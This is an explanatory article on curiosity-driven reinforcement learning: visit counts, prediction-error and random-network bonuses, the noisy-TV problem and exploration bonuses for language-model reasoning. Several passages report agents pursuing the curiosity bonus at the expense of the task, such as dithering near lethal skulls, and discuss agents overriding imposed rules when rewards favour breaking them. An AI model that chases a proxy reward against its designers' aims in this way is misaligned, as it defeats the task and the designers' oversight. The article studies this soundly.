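# Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning and agents that learn consequences rather than rules

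## Rules, consequences and how an agent learns either

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually the designer ties the reward to a task, such as points in a game or metres walked by a robot. Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finding things out, either in addition to the task reward or instead of it. Jürgen Schmidhuber built influential early versions in the early 1990s, about four decades after psychologists began to argue about why animals explore even when they get no food for it.

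Advocates of curiosity-driven reinforcement learning hope that, besides scoring better, an agent that has learned what its actions cause will act sensibly where a memorised rule would fail. Judging whether it will requires some technical concepts to define what it means for a program to have learned a rule or a consequence.

### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent observes a state *s* and picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* and returns a reward *r*. The transition probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance of reaching *s′* after taking *a* in *s*. It formally represents a consequence, the change in the world that follows from an action in a given situation. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does.

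The agent tries to maximise the sum of all its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. This is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Because the return includes future rewards, even a very simple agent can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. So every reinforcement learner is sensitive to consequences in the sense that they shape what it learns, even if it doesn't know what they are.

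The agent also has to try actions that don't look best at the moment, or it will never discover that its first guess was poor. The crudest method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Random picks take no account of what the agent already knows, so it wastes many of them on things it has seen a hundred times. Curiosity is an attempt to do better by changing the reward itself:

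r = r_ext + β · r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, which the designer attaches to the task, and r_int is the intrinsic reward, which a formula computes from the agent's own experience or knowledge without reference to any task (a bonus for surprise, for instance). The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one. The agent is an ordinary task learner when β = 0 and purely curious when r_ext is removed. The learning algorithm works the same way whatever the source of the reward, so adding curiosity does not by itself change what kind of knowledge the agent stores.

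### Storing what pays, or storing what happens

A model-free agent stores how well each action has paid. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps a number Q(*s*, *a*) for every action in every state, an estimate of the return that follows, and after each step nudges it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between the return the agent now expects (the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* in the new state *s′*) and the return it expected before. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves. The agent uses *s′* to calculate the update and then discards it, keeping only the new value and no record of what happened.

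A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next given its situation and an action. It also learns to estimate which outcomes bring reward. To choose an action, it uses the model to predict where each one would lead and picks the one with the best predicted return. This requires more computation at the moment of choice, and errors in the model add up when the agent looks many steps ahead. An agent can also combine a world model with stored values. Dyna, an algorithm Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, learns a model and then uses transitions simulated by it to train the stored values.

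### Two doors

A corridor ends in two doors. The left door leads to a room with food and the right door to a room with water. For now, the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching food and 0 for reaching water. After training, the model-free agent has stored two values, 1 for left and 0 for right, which in effect are the rule "go left". The model-based agent has stored that left leads to food, that right leads to water and, separately, that food is rewarded. Both agents go left every time, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching them in the corridor.

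Now the designer moves the reward from food to water and announces the change. The model-based agent combines the new reward with what it knows about the doors and goes right on its first trip. The model-free agent can't use the announcement, because its two door values contain no information about food or water, so it has to relearn them. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the agent picks a door at random on one trip in ten, so that it tries the right door about once in twenty trips. If that first happens on trip 20, the value of left has decayed to 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, while the first water reward raises the value of right from 0 to only 0.1, so the agent still prefers left. Three more unrewarded trips through the left door reduce its value to 0.098, and the agent first prefers the right door on trip 24. A larger step size shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

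If nobody tells the agents that water is now rewarded, the model-based agent also has to discover this by chance. Its advantage is that it can recompute everything else from that one new fact.

Suppose we then put the reward back on food, let both agents' behavior settle, and swap the rooms overnight. In the morning both go left and find water. The model-based agent is as wrong as the other because its knowledge of the doors is out of date. Its error is more useful, though, because it predicted food and got water, so it can correct its entry for the left door and keep its knowledge that food is rewarded. It learns nothing about the right door until it opens it, unless its model also includes the fact that there are only two rooms and that they can be swapped.

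An agent rewarded only for food learns a lot about the left door, where the food is, but has little reason to open the right one. Its world model therefore lacks information it will need when the food moves. A small curiosity reward for exploring the unfamiliar leads the agent to learn what is behind the right door before it needs to know.

Quick switching is evidence that an agent knows consequences only if the agent has never practised the switch. Suppose the model-free agent trains with a gauge on the wall that reads "hungry" on some days and "thirsty" on others, and is rewarded for entering the matching room. It will store a value for each door under each reading, so when the gauge changes it will switch doors at once, just as the other agent does. An agent with a long enough list of rules will act as if it knew the consequences in every situation on the list.

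### The other kind of rule

"Go left" is a rule that the agent learned. A rule can also be something people impose, such as "never open the left door", because the floor behind it is rotten. It makes sense to use one word for both, since an agent can follow either without predicting anything. A learned rule summarizes past rewards, and further training overwrites it when the rewards change. A designer wants an imposed rule to hold even when the rewards favor breaking it. The agent should still follow it when the food behind the left door doubles, and when its own model predicts, perhaps wrongly, that the floor will bear its weight.

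A designer can impose a simple rule against an action by removing it from the set available to the agent or by subtracting a penalty whenever the agent takes it. The agent weighs a penalty against the reward it expects, so a penalty of 5 deters an agent that expects food worth 1 but not one that expects food worth 10. Removing the action stops both agents. A model-based agent can work under either arrangement, because it plans over the actions that remain and takes any penalties into account.

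The two-door example shows that stored consequences work better than stored habits when the reward moves, but it leaves open whether knowing consequences could replace a constraint. Some of the appeal of the slogan that AI should learn consequences rather than rules seems to come from confusing habits with constraints. The model-based agent used its knowledge to reach whatever was rewarded. It went for the water as readily as it had gone for the food, and would have done the same for something another agent needed more.

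### Who wants to build such agents

The best-known recent case for agents that learn from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems trained on human text and ratings are running out of useful material in mathematics, coding and science, and that the next large source of data will be agents' own interaction with the world. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

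Silver and Sutton's complaint about human ratings is close to the distinction between the two doors. A rater usually approves or rejects an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. The agent therefore learns what raters expect to work, and it can't be rewarded for a strategy whose value they don't see. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment after the agent has acted. A report from someone who ate the cake would count as grounded, but an expert's rating of the recipe would not. They also want agents to plan with a world model, so that a health assistant would predict how a user's sleep or heart rate might change before it recommended a gym.

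The essay mentions curiosity only in passing, among older exploration techniques that deserve another look. Most of the rewards it proposes are extrinsic. A learned reward function selects measurable signals, such as exam results for someone learning Spanish, and user feedback adjusts the function over time. The essay strongly advocates learning from consequences, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that curiosity is the way to do so.

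"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour upsets people and change course, and that its designers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it did great harm. Silver and Sutton concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene with such agents, that the agents' thinking may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. These concessions seem central, since correction by trial and error works only when the errors do tolerable harm.

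Both men have since started companies. In January 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silver was leaving to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. By September, the company had added six "cofounders", four of them his former DeepMind colleagues (Fortune, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, says the company plans to build a "superlearner" that uses no pre-training or imitation and learns from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". The announcement is good evidence of the company's intentions, but it doesn't show that the plan will work.

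Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can learn it all in advance, so agents must keep learning wherever they are. On this view, situations like the swapped rooms are normal. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton dismissed any simulation of the world as "microscopic", which is hard to reconcile with Silver's plan for a world built to teach agents. Javed was milder, saying that agents should learn from simulators provided that they make the simulators themselves. He argued that an agent can repair its own model when a prediction fails, whereas errors in a simulator built by engineers remain until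 the engineers notice them.

Sutton also said in that interview, too strongly, that the field has no system that learns a model and then plans with it. The essay he wrote with Silver cites one, DeepMind's MuZero, which played Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself, and Oak Lab means to fill that gap. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk, describes an agent that constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of attaining that feature, learns how to attain it, learns a model of where that behaviour leads, and plans with the model. In the corridor, the agent could then treat "get to the water" as a single step in a plan instead of thinking about each footfall.

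### Four claims

Put together, the hope for curious agents comes to a chain of four claims.

1. Curiosity gathers informative experience. The agent opens the right door although the left one feeds it. It might instead stand in the corridor and watch a flickering lamp that it can never learn to predict.
2. That experience yields a world model which the agent can reuse for tasks it did not have in view at the time. An agent can visit both rooms many times and keep only a tally of what each visit paid.
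3. The agent then acts on predicted consequences. This is easy to take for granted. A curious agent may contain a predictor whose only job is to compute the bonus, while its actions come from stored values, and when the reward moves it will be as slow as any other model-free learner.
4. Among other agents, all this produces cooperation that carries over to new partners and new settings. The company Softmax hopes for something of the kind under the name "organic alignment". But two agents that share the corridor may simply settle into a habit in which one always takes the left door and the other the right, and a newcomer with the opposite habit will walk straight into one of them.

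Each claim can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Cooperation between agents is also not enough to establish the fourth claim, because agents can learn to cooperate for reasons unrelated to curiosity. Two agents trained on a shared reward, for example, may well work together without either learning what its actions cause.

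## Rewards for surprise and novelty

The first of the four claims was that curiosity gathers informative experience. That depends on how the curiosity reward is calculated. The best-known formulas reward an agent for reaching places it has rarely visited or for seeing things it failed to predict.

### When reward is rare

Until a reinforcement learner finds some reward, it acts more or less at random. Suppose an agent must pass through twenty corridors in a row, each with two doors. One door leads to the next corridor and the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is food beyond the twentieth corridor. An agent that picks doors at random reaches the food on one attempt in 2²⁰, or about a million, and each extra corridor doubles the average number of attempts it needs.

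Yet there are only twenty corridors to learn. A curiosity bonus would make the agent prefer the sixth corridor, which it has seen once, to the first five, which it has seen hundreds of times. The agent would soon learn which doors lead to the sixth corridor, and then which door leads to the seventh. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from long before it reaches the food.

Researchers have mostly tested such bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and opens doors while dodging deadly obstacles. Rewards are often hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million.

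### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N(*s*), the number of times the agent has visited state *s*:

β · r_int = β / √N(s)

With a weight β of 0.1, the bonus β/√N falls from 0.1 at the first visit to a state to 0.05 at the fourth and 0.01 at the hundredth. The error of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus falls about as fast as the agent's uncertainty about what happens in that state. A hundred visits to one corridor earn about 1.86 in total, while one visit each to a hundred corridors would earn 10. Because the agent maximises its whole future return, it will walk through several familiar corridors to reach a new one.

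Counting works when the agent can recognise a state it has been in before. On a video screen, almost every frame differs from every other by a few pixels, so nearly all the counts would be 1. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues addressed this with pseudo-counts. They trained a model to estimate each frame's probability, and derived a count from how much the estimate rose after the model trained on that frame. A new frame that resembles many earlier ones therefore gets a high count. Burda and colleagues credit the method with exploring 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier agents couldn't reliably leave the first.

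### Errors in predicting one's own effects

A designer can also reward surprise directly, by having a world model predict the next frame and using the model's prediction error as the bonus. But most of what changes in an image has nothing to do with the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps looking at the tree.

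Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, makes its predictions about a filtered version of the image. It has three trained parts:

1. An encoder φ turns each frame into a list of 288 numbers, its features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive frames, φ(*s*) and φ(*s′*), and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this guess.
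3. A forward model receives φ(*s*) and the action *a*, and predicts φ(*s′*).

The bonus is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant η:

r_int = (η/2) · ‖ φ̂(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

Here φ̂(*s′*) is the prediction and φ(*s′*) is the encoder's output for the real next frame. For example, with only two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and an outcome of (0.5, 0.5) give a squared distance of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. With η = 1, the bonus is 0.125.

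The inverse model filters out details that don't help predict the agent's action. If the agent steps left, the walls shift to the right on its screen, which reveals the action. The leaves flutter the same way whichever way it steps, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep them, and any details the encoder drops can't add to the error.

The filter may remove too much, though. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But if the car takes the same course whatever the agent does, its position doesn't help infer the agent's action either, so the training objective doesn't distinguish the car from the leaves until it hits the agent.

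Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built on the shooter *Doom*, with a single reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it always found it with the module and never found it using the same learning algorithm without curiosity. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs, while a version that predicted raw pixels failed in every run. When the researchers replaced 40% of the picture with white noise, the full module still achieved a perfect score from 270 steps, but the pixel version, which had succeeded from that distance without noise, did much worse.

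In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward from the game, the curious agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, presumably because dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict. It stopped 38% of the way in, at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. With 14 actions available, a random player would produce a given sequence of 15 about once in 10¹⁷ tries. The bonus could draw the agent to the edge, but the agent got no bonus for scenery it had not yet reached.

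An agent can also run out of surprises. When Pathak and colleagues moved the trained agent to the third level without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After 1.5 million more iterations on curiosity alone, it covered only 97.5. It had reached a part it couldn't pass, and everything before that part had become predictable. That left almost no bonus to learn from, so its policy got worse.

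The forward model is a kind of world model, but it is used only to compute the bonus. A model-free policy chooses the actions, so the module is an example of the gap in the third claim.

### Imitating a random network

Random Network Distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, does without predictions of the future altogether. It uses two neural networks. The target network *f* gets random weights at the start and never changes. It converts each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The predictor network *f̂* trains on the observations that the agent collects, and learns to produce the same numbers as the target. The bonus is the predictor's remaining error:

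r_int = ‖ f̂(s) − f(s) ‖²

Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. The prediction error is therefore small in a room the agent has often seen and large in a new one, so it serves as a rough count of visits without requiring frames to match exactly. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new examples of that digit fell as they added more of them to the training data.

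Predicting the output of a random target network has an advantage over predicting the next frame. The next frame may depend on chance, as with a coin toss, and then the prediction error never goes away (the noisy-TV problem). The target's output depends only on the current observation, and a network of the same kind could in principle reproduce it exactly, so the remaining error comes mostly from the observation being unfamiliar.

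However, the formula does not include an action or a next state. A random-network bonus can lead an agent to explore a temple of locked rooms without the agent storing any predictions about what a key does. Anything the agent learns about consequences has to come from another part of the system.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes two practical drawbacks of the method. It is sensitive to how the designer sets the random weights, and its bonus fades as the predictor gets better at imitating the target everywhere.

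### Novelty today, novelty over a lifetime

A bonus that fades for good leaves the agent with little reason to search a familiar building again, even if something in it may have changed. In 2020 Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind answered this with *Never Give Up*, which keeps two records of novelty and multiplies them:

r_int = r_episode · min( max(α, 1), 5 )

An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The first factor, r_episode, is roughly 1/√n, where *n* is the number of earlier moments in the same episode that resemble the present one. The memory of these moments is cleared when the episode ends. Resemblance is measured with features trained to infer which action the agent took, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The second factor, α, covers the agent's whole life and equals 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the random-network error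 exceeds its running average.

When the agent enters a room it has known for years, the random-network error is low, so the second factor stays at its floor of 1 and the first visit of an episode still earns the full episodic bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent stays in the room. If the error in a room is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the first visit earns three times as much. The factor is capped at 5 so that a single freak observation can't dominate. Because the factor never falls below 1, lifelong familiarity can't cancel the episodic bonus, and the agent keeps exploring in every episode.

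*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives, and this objective gave the best transfer on image-based tasks with combinable parts.

### Playing for the bonus alone

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by a team that included Burda and Pathak, trained agents on curiosity with no task reward. Burda and colleagues report its finding that predicting the next frame in the features of a random network typically worked as well as predicting it in any other feature space. This weakens the case for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's careful filtering, which seems to matter mainly where there is a lot to filter out. The team also argued that designers should not end the intrinsic return when the game ends. If death cuts off all future bonuses, the designer has given the agent a reason to avoid death, so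 curiosity is no longer its only motive.

Burda and colleagues trained agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge* with the random-network bonus and no access to the score. The agents found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. Four of five runs in the best setting reached a top score of 6,700 at some point, though the agents weren't rewarded for repeating it. Exploring raised the score because the game's designers put the keys and the points on the way to new rooms. It needn't help with tasks that aren't designed around exploration, such as work in a warehouse.

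When the agents could see the score as well, the final averages in six games were these:

| Game | No bonus | Next-frame prediction error | Random-network bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
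| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The method became famous for its result in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where no earlier agent had beaten the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. This took about two billion frames of play. But the bonus made little difference in *Gravitar* and almost none in *Solaris*, and no agent scored a point in *Pitfall!*

Even in its best game, the agent usually failed to finish the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus is sufficient for dealing with the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for long-term planning.

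Later agents have surpassed these scores. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, built on Never Give Up, beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games, including the ones where the random-network bonus had failed. A year later, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published Go-Explore, which far outscored earlier agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore keeps an archive of promising places, returns to one, and explores from there. In its best-known form, it returns by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot in a kitchen can't do.

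### What the bonus does to the finished agent

Burda and colleagues noticed that once a trained agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often stayed near something lethal, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or stepping on and off a disappearing bridge. They called this "dancing with skulls" and suggested that dangerous moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and hard to survive, and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

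Adding an intrinsic bonus to the reward changes the agent's task. The best policy for maximising r_ext + β · r_int may be a poor one for maximising r_ext alone. The bonus is meant to help the agent find external reward, but the agent may pursue the bonus at the expense of that reward.

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much these bonuses change an agent's behaviour. They used five small grid-world tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door, and chose ones that an agent could mostly learn without a bonus, to give them a baseline. They trained agents with no bonus, with a visit count, with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and with a bonus for acting unpredictably, ten runs each. To compare two trained agents, they measured the share of 5,000 steps that each spent on every square and added up the absolute differences. The result is 0 if both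 agents divide their time among the squares in the same way, and 2 if they have no squares in common.

Across four of the tasks, the divergence from the bonus-free agent ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 for the visit count and from 0.27 to 0.77 for the curiosity module. A value of 0.6 means the agents spent 30% of their time in different places. But bonus-free agents from separate training runs would also differ from one another, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report how much, so it is hard to know how much of the divergence the bonus caused.

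Divergence also sometimes helped. In the smaller task with a key, two of ten runs without a bonus never learned to reach the goal, and adding the visit-count bonus fixed this. In a larger version, only agents with the visit-count bonus succeeded, in four of ten runs. But in a map of four rooms with a moving goal, plain bonuses lowered the average score, and the agents' paths suggest that they kept exploring inside rooms when they should have gone on to the next. Bonuses seem to help when reward is hard to find and to hinder agents otherwise.

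One reply is to choose a bonus that provably can't change which policy is best. The classic construction, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, assigns a potential Φ(*s*) to every state and pays the change in potential:

r_int = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the terms of these bonuses cancel from one step to the next. The agent gains γΦ(*s₁*) on the first step and loses the same amount, after discounting, on the second. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(*s₀*) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

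Curiosity bonuses don't have this form, because they depend on the agent's history and not only on the state. Grant Forbes and colleagues extended the idea to cover them with Generalized Reward Matching, which deducts each bonus later in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the method cancels a bonus of 0.1 by deducting 0.137 three steps later, since 0.137 × 0.9³ is about 0.1. An agent that foresaw every deduction would have no reason to seek the bonus. The method presumably helps because an agent discovers the bonus before it learns that its own actions led to the deduction.

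Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also tested this, though not independently, since Forbes co-wrote both works. With the visit count, matching raised the number of successful runs from four to six in the large key task but lowered it from ten to seven in a task with a red and a blue door. In an empty room, it nearly doubled the visit-count agent's divergence from the bonus-free agent, from 0.42 to 0.79. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible policy, because short training runs like these can end before the agent reaches it. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the length of the runs, but its settings work out to about two million frames, compared with Burda's two billion.

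A cruder remedy is to gradually reduce β to zero during training. The agent then finishes by training on the task alone, but it needs enough time to unlearn its behavior around the skulls.

### Bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used these bonuses to train language models to reason. The usual method starts with a model that can already write plausible solutions to, for example, a maths problem. The model writes several, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This resembles the twenty corridors because only the final answer earns a reward, not the steps leading to it, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes. In GRPO, the most common algorithm, each answer's score is its reward relative to the average of its group. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, the differences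 are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training also tends to narrow the model to a few approaches, so that it rarely samples others.

"Curiosity" means less for a language model writing a proof than for an agent exploring a maze. When the model writes the next word, the new state is the old text plus that word. The only thing it can't predict is whether the checker will accept the proof, so a curiosity bonus rewards unusual answers. The bonus may make the model better at mathematics, but that is weak evidence that curiosity teaches an agent what its actions do to the world.

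Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They sorted solutions into cells by their content and counted visits to each cell, but most solutions landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts distinguished almost nothing. They then built two bonuses from the model itself. The first is the average improbability that the model assigned to its own words:

r_int = −(1/T) · Σ log π(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁, q)

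Here *q* is the question, *oₜ* is the token (roughly, a word) at position *t*, and π is the probability that the model gave that token. The bonus is larger for less probable answers. Because gibberish is also improbable, Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. The bonus then favours unfamiliar answers among the right ones and penalises confident answers most among the wrong ones. The second bonus is used with PPO, an algorithm with a separate network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will get. Dai and colleagues gave this network several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and used the heads' disagreement as the bonus.

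On a model with four billion parameters, the first bonus raised the average score over four sets of maths problems from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6%. With sixteen heads, the second bonus raised it from 46.5% with plain PPO to 48.6%, but two heads gave almost no improvement. When Dai and colleagues kept the first bonus's weight constant throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as with plain GRPO. They got the full gain only when they kept the weight high early on and then cut it abruptly.

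Researchers in 2026 disagreed about whether the model that will eventually answer questions should receive a bonus. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct, and measures it as the distance in meaning from the most similar earlier answer to the same problem. On six sets of maths problems, this bonus alone raised the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 47.1% with GRPO to 51.1%. Adding a second technique, which restarts failed attempts from a promising intermediate step, raised accuracy to 52.0%. The full method gained only one point on another small model.

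Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, got the opposite result with a random-network bonus, although they too gave it only for correct answers. Adding the bonus to DAPO, a stronger relative of GRPO, lowered average accuracy on five sets of maths problems from 45.63% to 45.08%. The drop is small, but it recurred on two other models. The bonus also lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following to below their level before training. They attribute this to the reward, which covers only mathematics and so doesn't measure what the search for novelty damages elsewhere. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report accuracy outside mathematics, so they could have missed similar damage.

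Punjwani and Goldblum's remedy is to explore with a throwaway copy of the model. This copy trains with the bonus, and a filter keeps its shortest correct solution to each problem. A second copy learns from those solutions and then trains on correctness alone. They count Go-Explore, which also searched first and imitated afterwards, as a forerunner. One round reached 48.93%, and four rounds with several explorers reached 51.81%. DAPO alone reached 47.28% even with four times as many training steps. The gain didn't depend much on the kind of novelty, since two other bonuses also beat plain DAPO in a single round. This approach seems the more promising because it gets the benefit of the bonus without leaving it in the finished model's reward. However, these results all come from models with at most four billion parameters, and nobody has shown that they hold for large ones.

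A language model that uses tools is closer to the agent in the maze, because it can't foresee what a search will return. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus that added 0.1 to the model's reward whenever it retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found. Training on the task reward alone expanded the agent's abilities more than training with the bonus did. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so the bonus had little to add. A hardware conflict also stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

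## Rewards for what can still be learned

A bonus for prediction error should fade as the agent learns, so that the agent moves on to something it can't yet predict. But the error never fades when the outcome is random. If a television shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button, the world model will get the next picture wrong every time, and the agent can keep collecting the bonus without exploring anything else. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *World Discovery Models* (2019) traces the warning about it to 2007 work by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues.

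Random events remain surprising even to an agent with a perfect world model. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* defines surprise as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. If each button press switches a television to one of thirty equally likely channels, a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/30. Every press then produces a surprise of log 30, or about 3.4, however long the agent watches.

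### A television in the maze

In that study, the researchers hadn't seen their agents get stuck like this in video games, so they built a test. The agent started in one room of a nine-room 3D maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It never got there without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to get there every time.

The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and the features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training. The module's filter tends to keep the television picture because, unlike leaves in a breeze, the picture changes in response to the agent's action and so helps to reveal what the agent did.

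### Reducible and irreducible error

A world model can be wrong because it hasn't learned enough or because the outcome is random. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability *p* and the model predicts heads with probability *q*. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average squared error is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Learning can reduce (*q* − *p*)² to zero, so this is the reducible, or epistemic, error. The remaining *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible, or aleatoric, error. A model that starts at *q* = 0.5 has an average error of 0.25 on a fair coin, all of it irreducible. On a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, its average error is also 0.25, but 0.16 of that is reducible. The agent therefore can't tell from the size of the error which coin is worth studying.

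Information gain does better because it measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For example, an agent might try both a fair coin and a lever that always turns on a light. It begins by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, both for the coin landing heads and for the lever working.

| | Squared error | Expected information gain (nats) |
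|---|---|---|
| Coin, first flip | 0.25 | 0.193 |
| Coin, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Lever, first pull | 0.25 | 0.193 |
| Lever, after 100 pulls | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

The error on the coin stays at 0.25 forever, but the agent soon learns almost nothing about the coin's bias from one more flip. With the lever, both the error and the information gained from another pull shrink towards zero. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the small chance that the lever will fail on the next pull.

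Whether prediction error is irreducible depends on the agent as well as the world. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a partly hidden environment can trap a curious agent just as real randomness does. A shuffled deck has a definite order, but a player who can't see it can't reliably predict the next card.

### Rewarding the fall in error

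In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent when its model improves. The simplest version of this idea, learning progress, compares the model's error on a transition before and after training on it:

r_int = e_t(s, a) − e_{t+1}(s, a)

Here *e_t* is the error before the update and *e_{t+1}* is the error of the updated model on the same transition. This takes little computation, since it needs only one model and one extra prediction. But a single update can look like progress when there is none. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the coin lands heads, and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent gets a bonus of 0.0475. When the next flip lands tails, the agent gets a similar bonus for moving the prediction back.

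Averaging fixes this. In 2007 Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner sorted a robot's experience into regions of similar situations and rewarded the fall in average error within each region:

r_int = ē(region, earlier) − ē(region, recent)

An agent rewarded for reducing its average prediction error gets nothing for watching a fair coin, because that error doesn't fall. The reward is slow to respond, since the agent needs many trials in a region before it can tell whether the average has changed. The agent may also give up too early on something hard. If its juggling would improve only after a thousand attempts, it will probably have moved on by then. And if its model forgets what it learned, the agent can be rewarded again for relearning it.

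### Measuring the change in beliefs

Information gain can also serve as the reward directly:

r_int = D_KL[ p(w | D, s, a, s′) ‖ p(w | D) ]

The weights *w* are the adjustable numbers in the world model, *D* is the agent's experience so far, and p(*w* | *D*) is the agent's belief about which weights are right. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief is from the old one. It is zero if the observation didn't change the belief.

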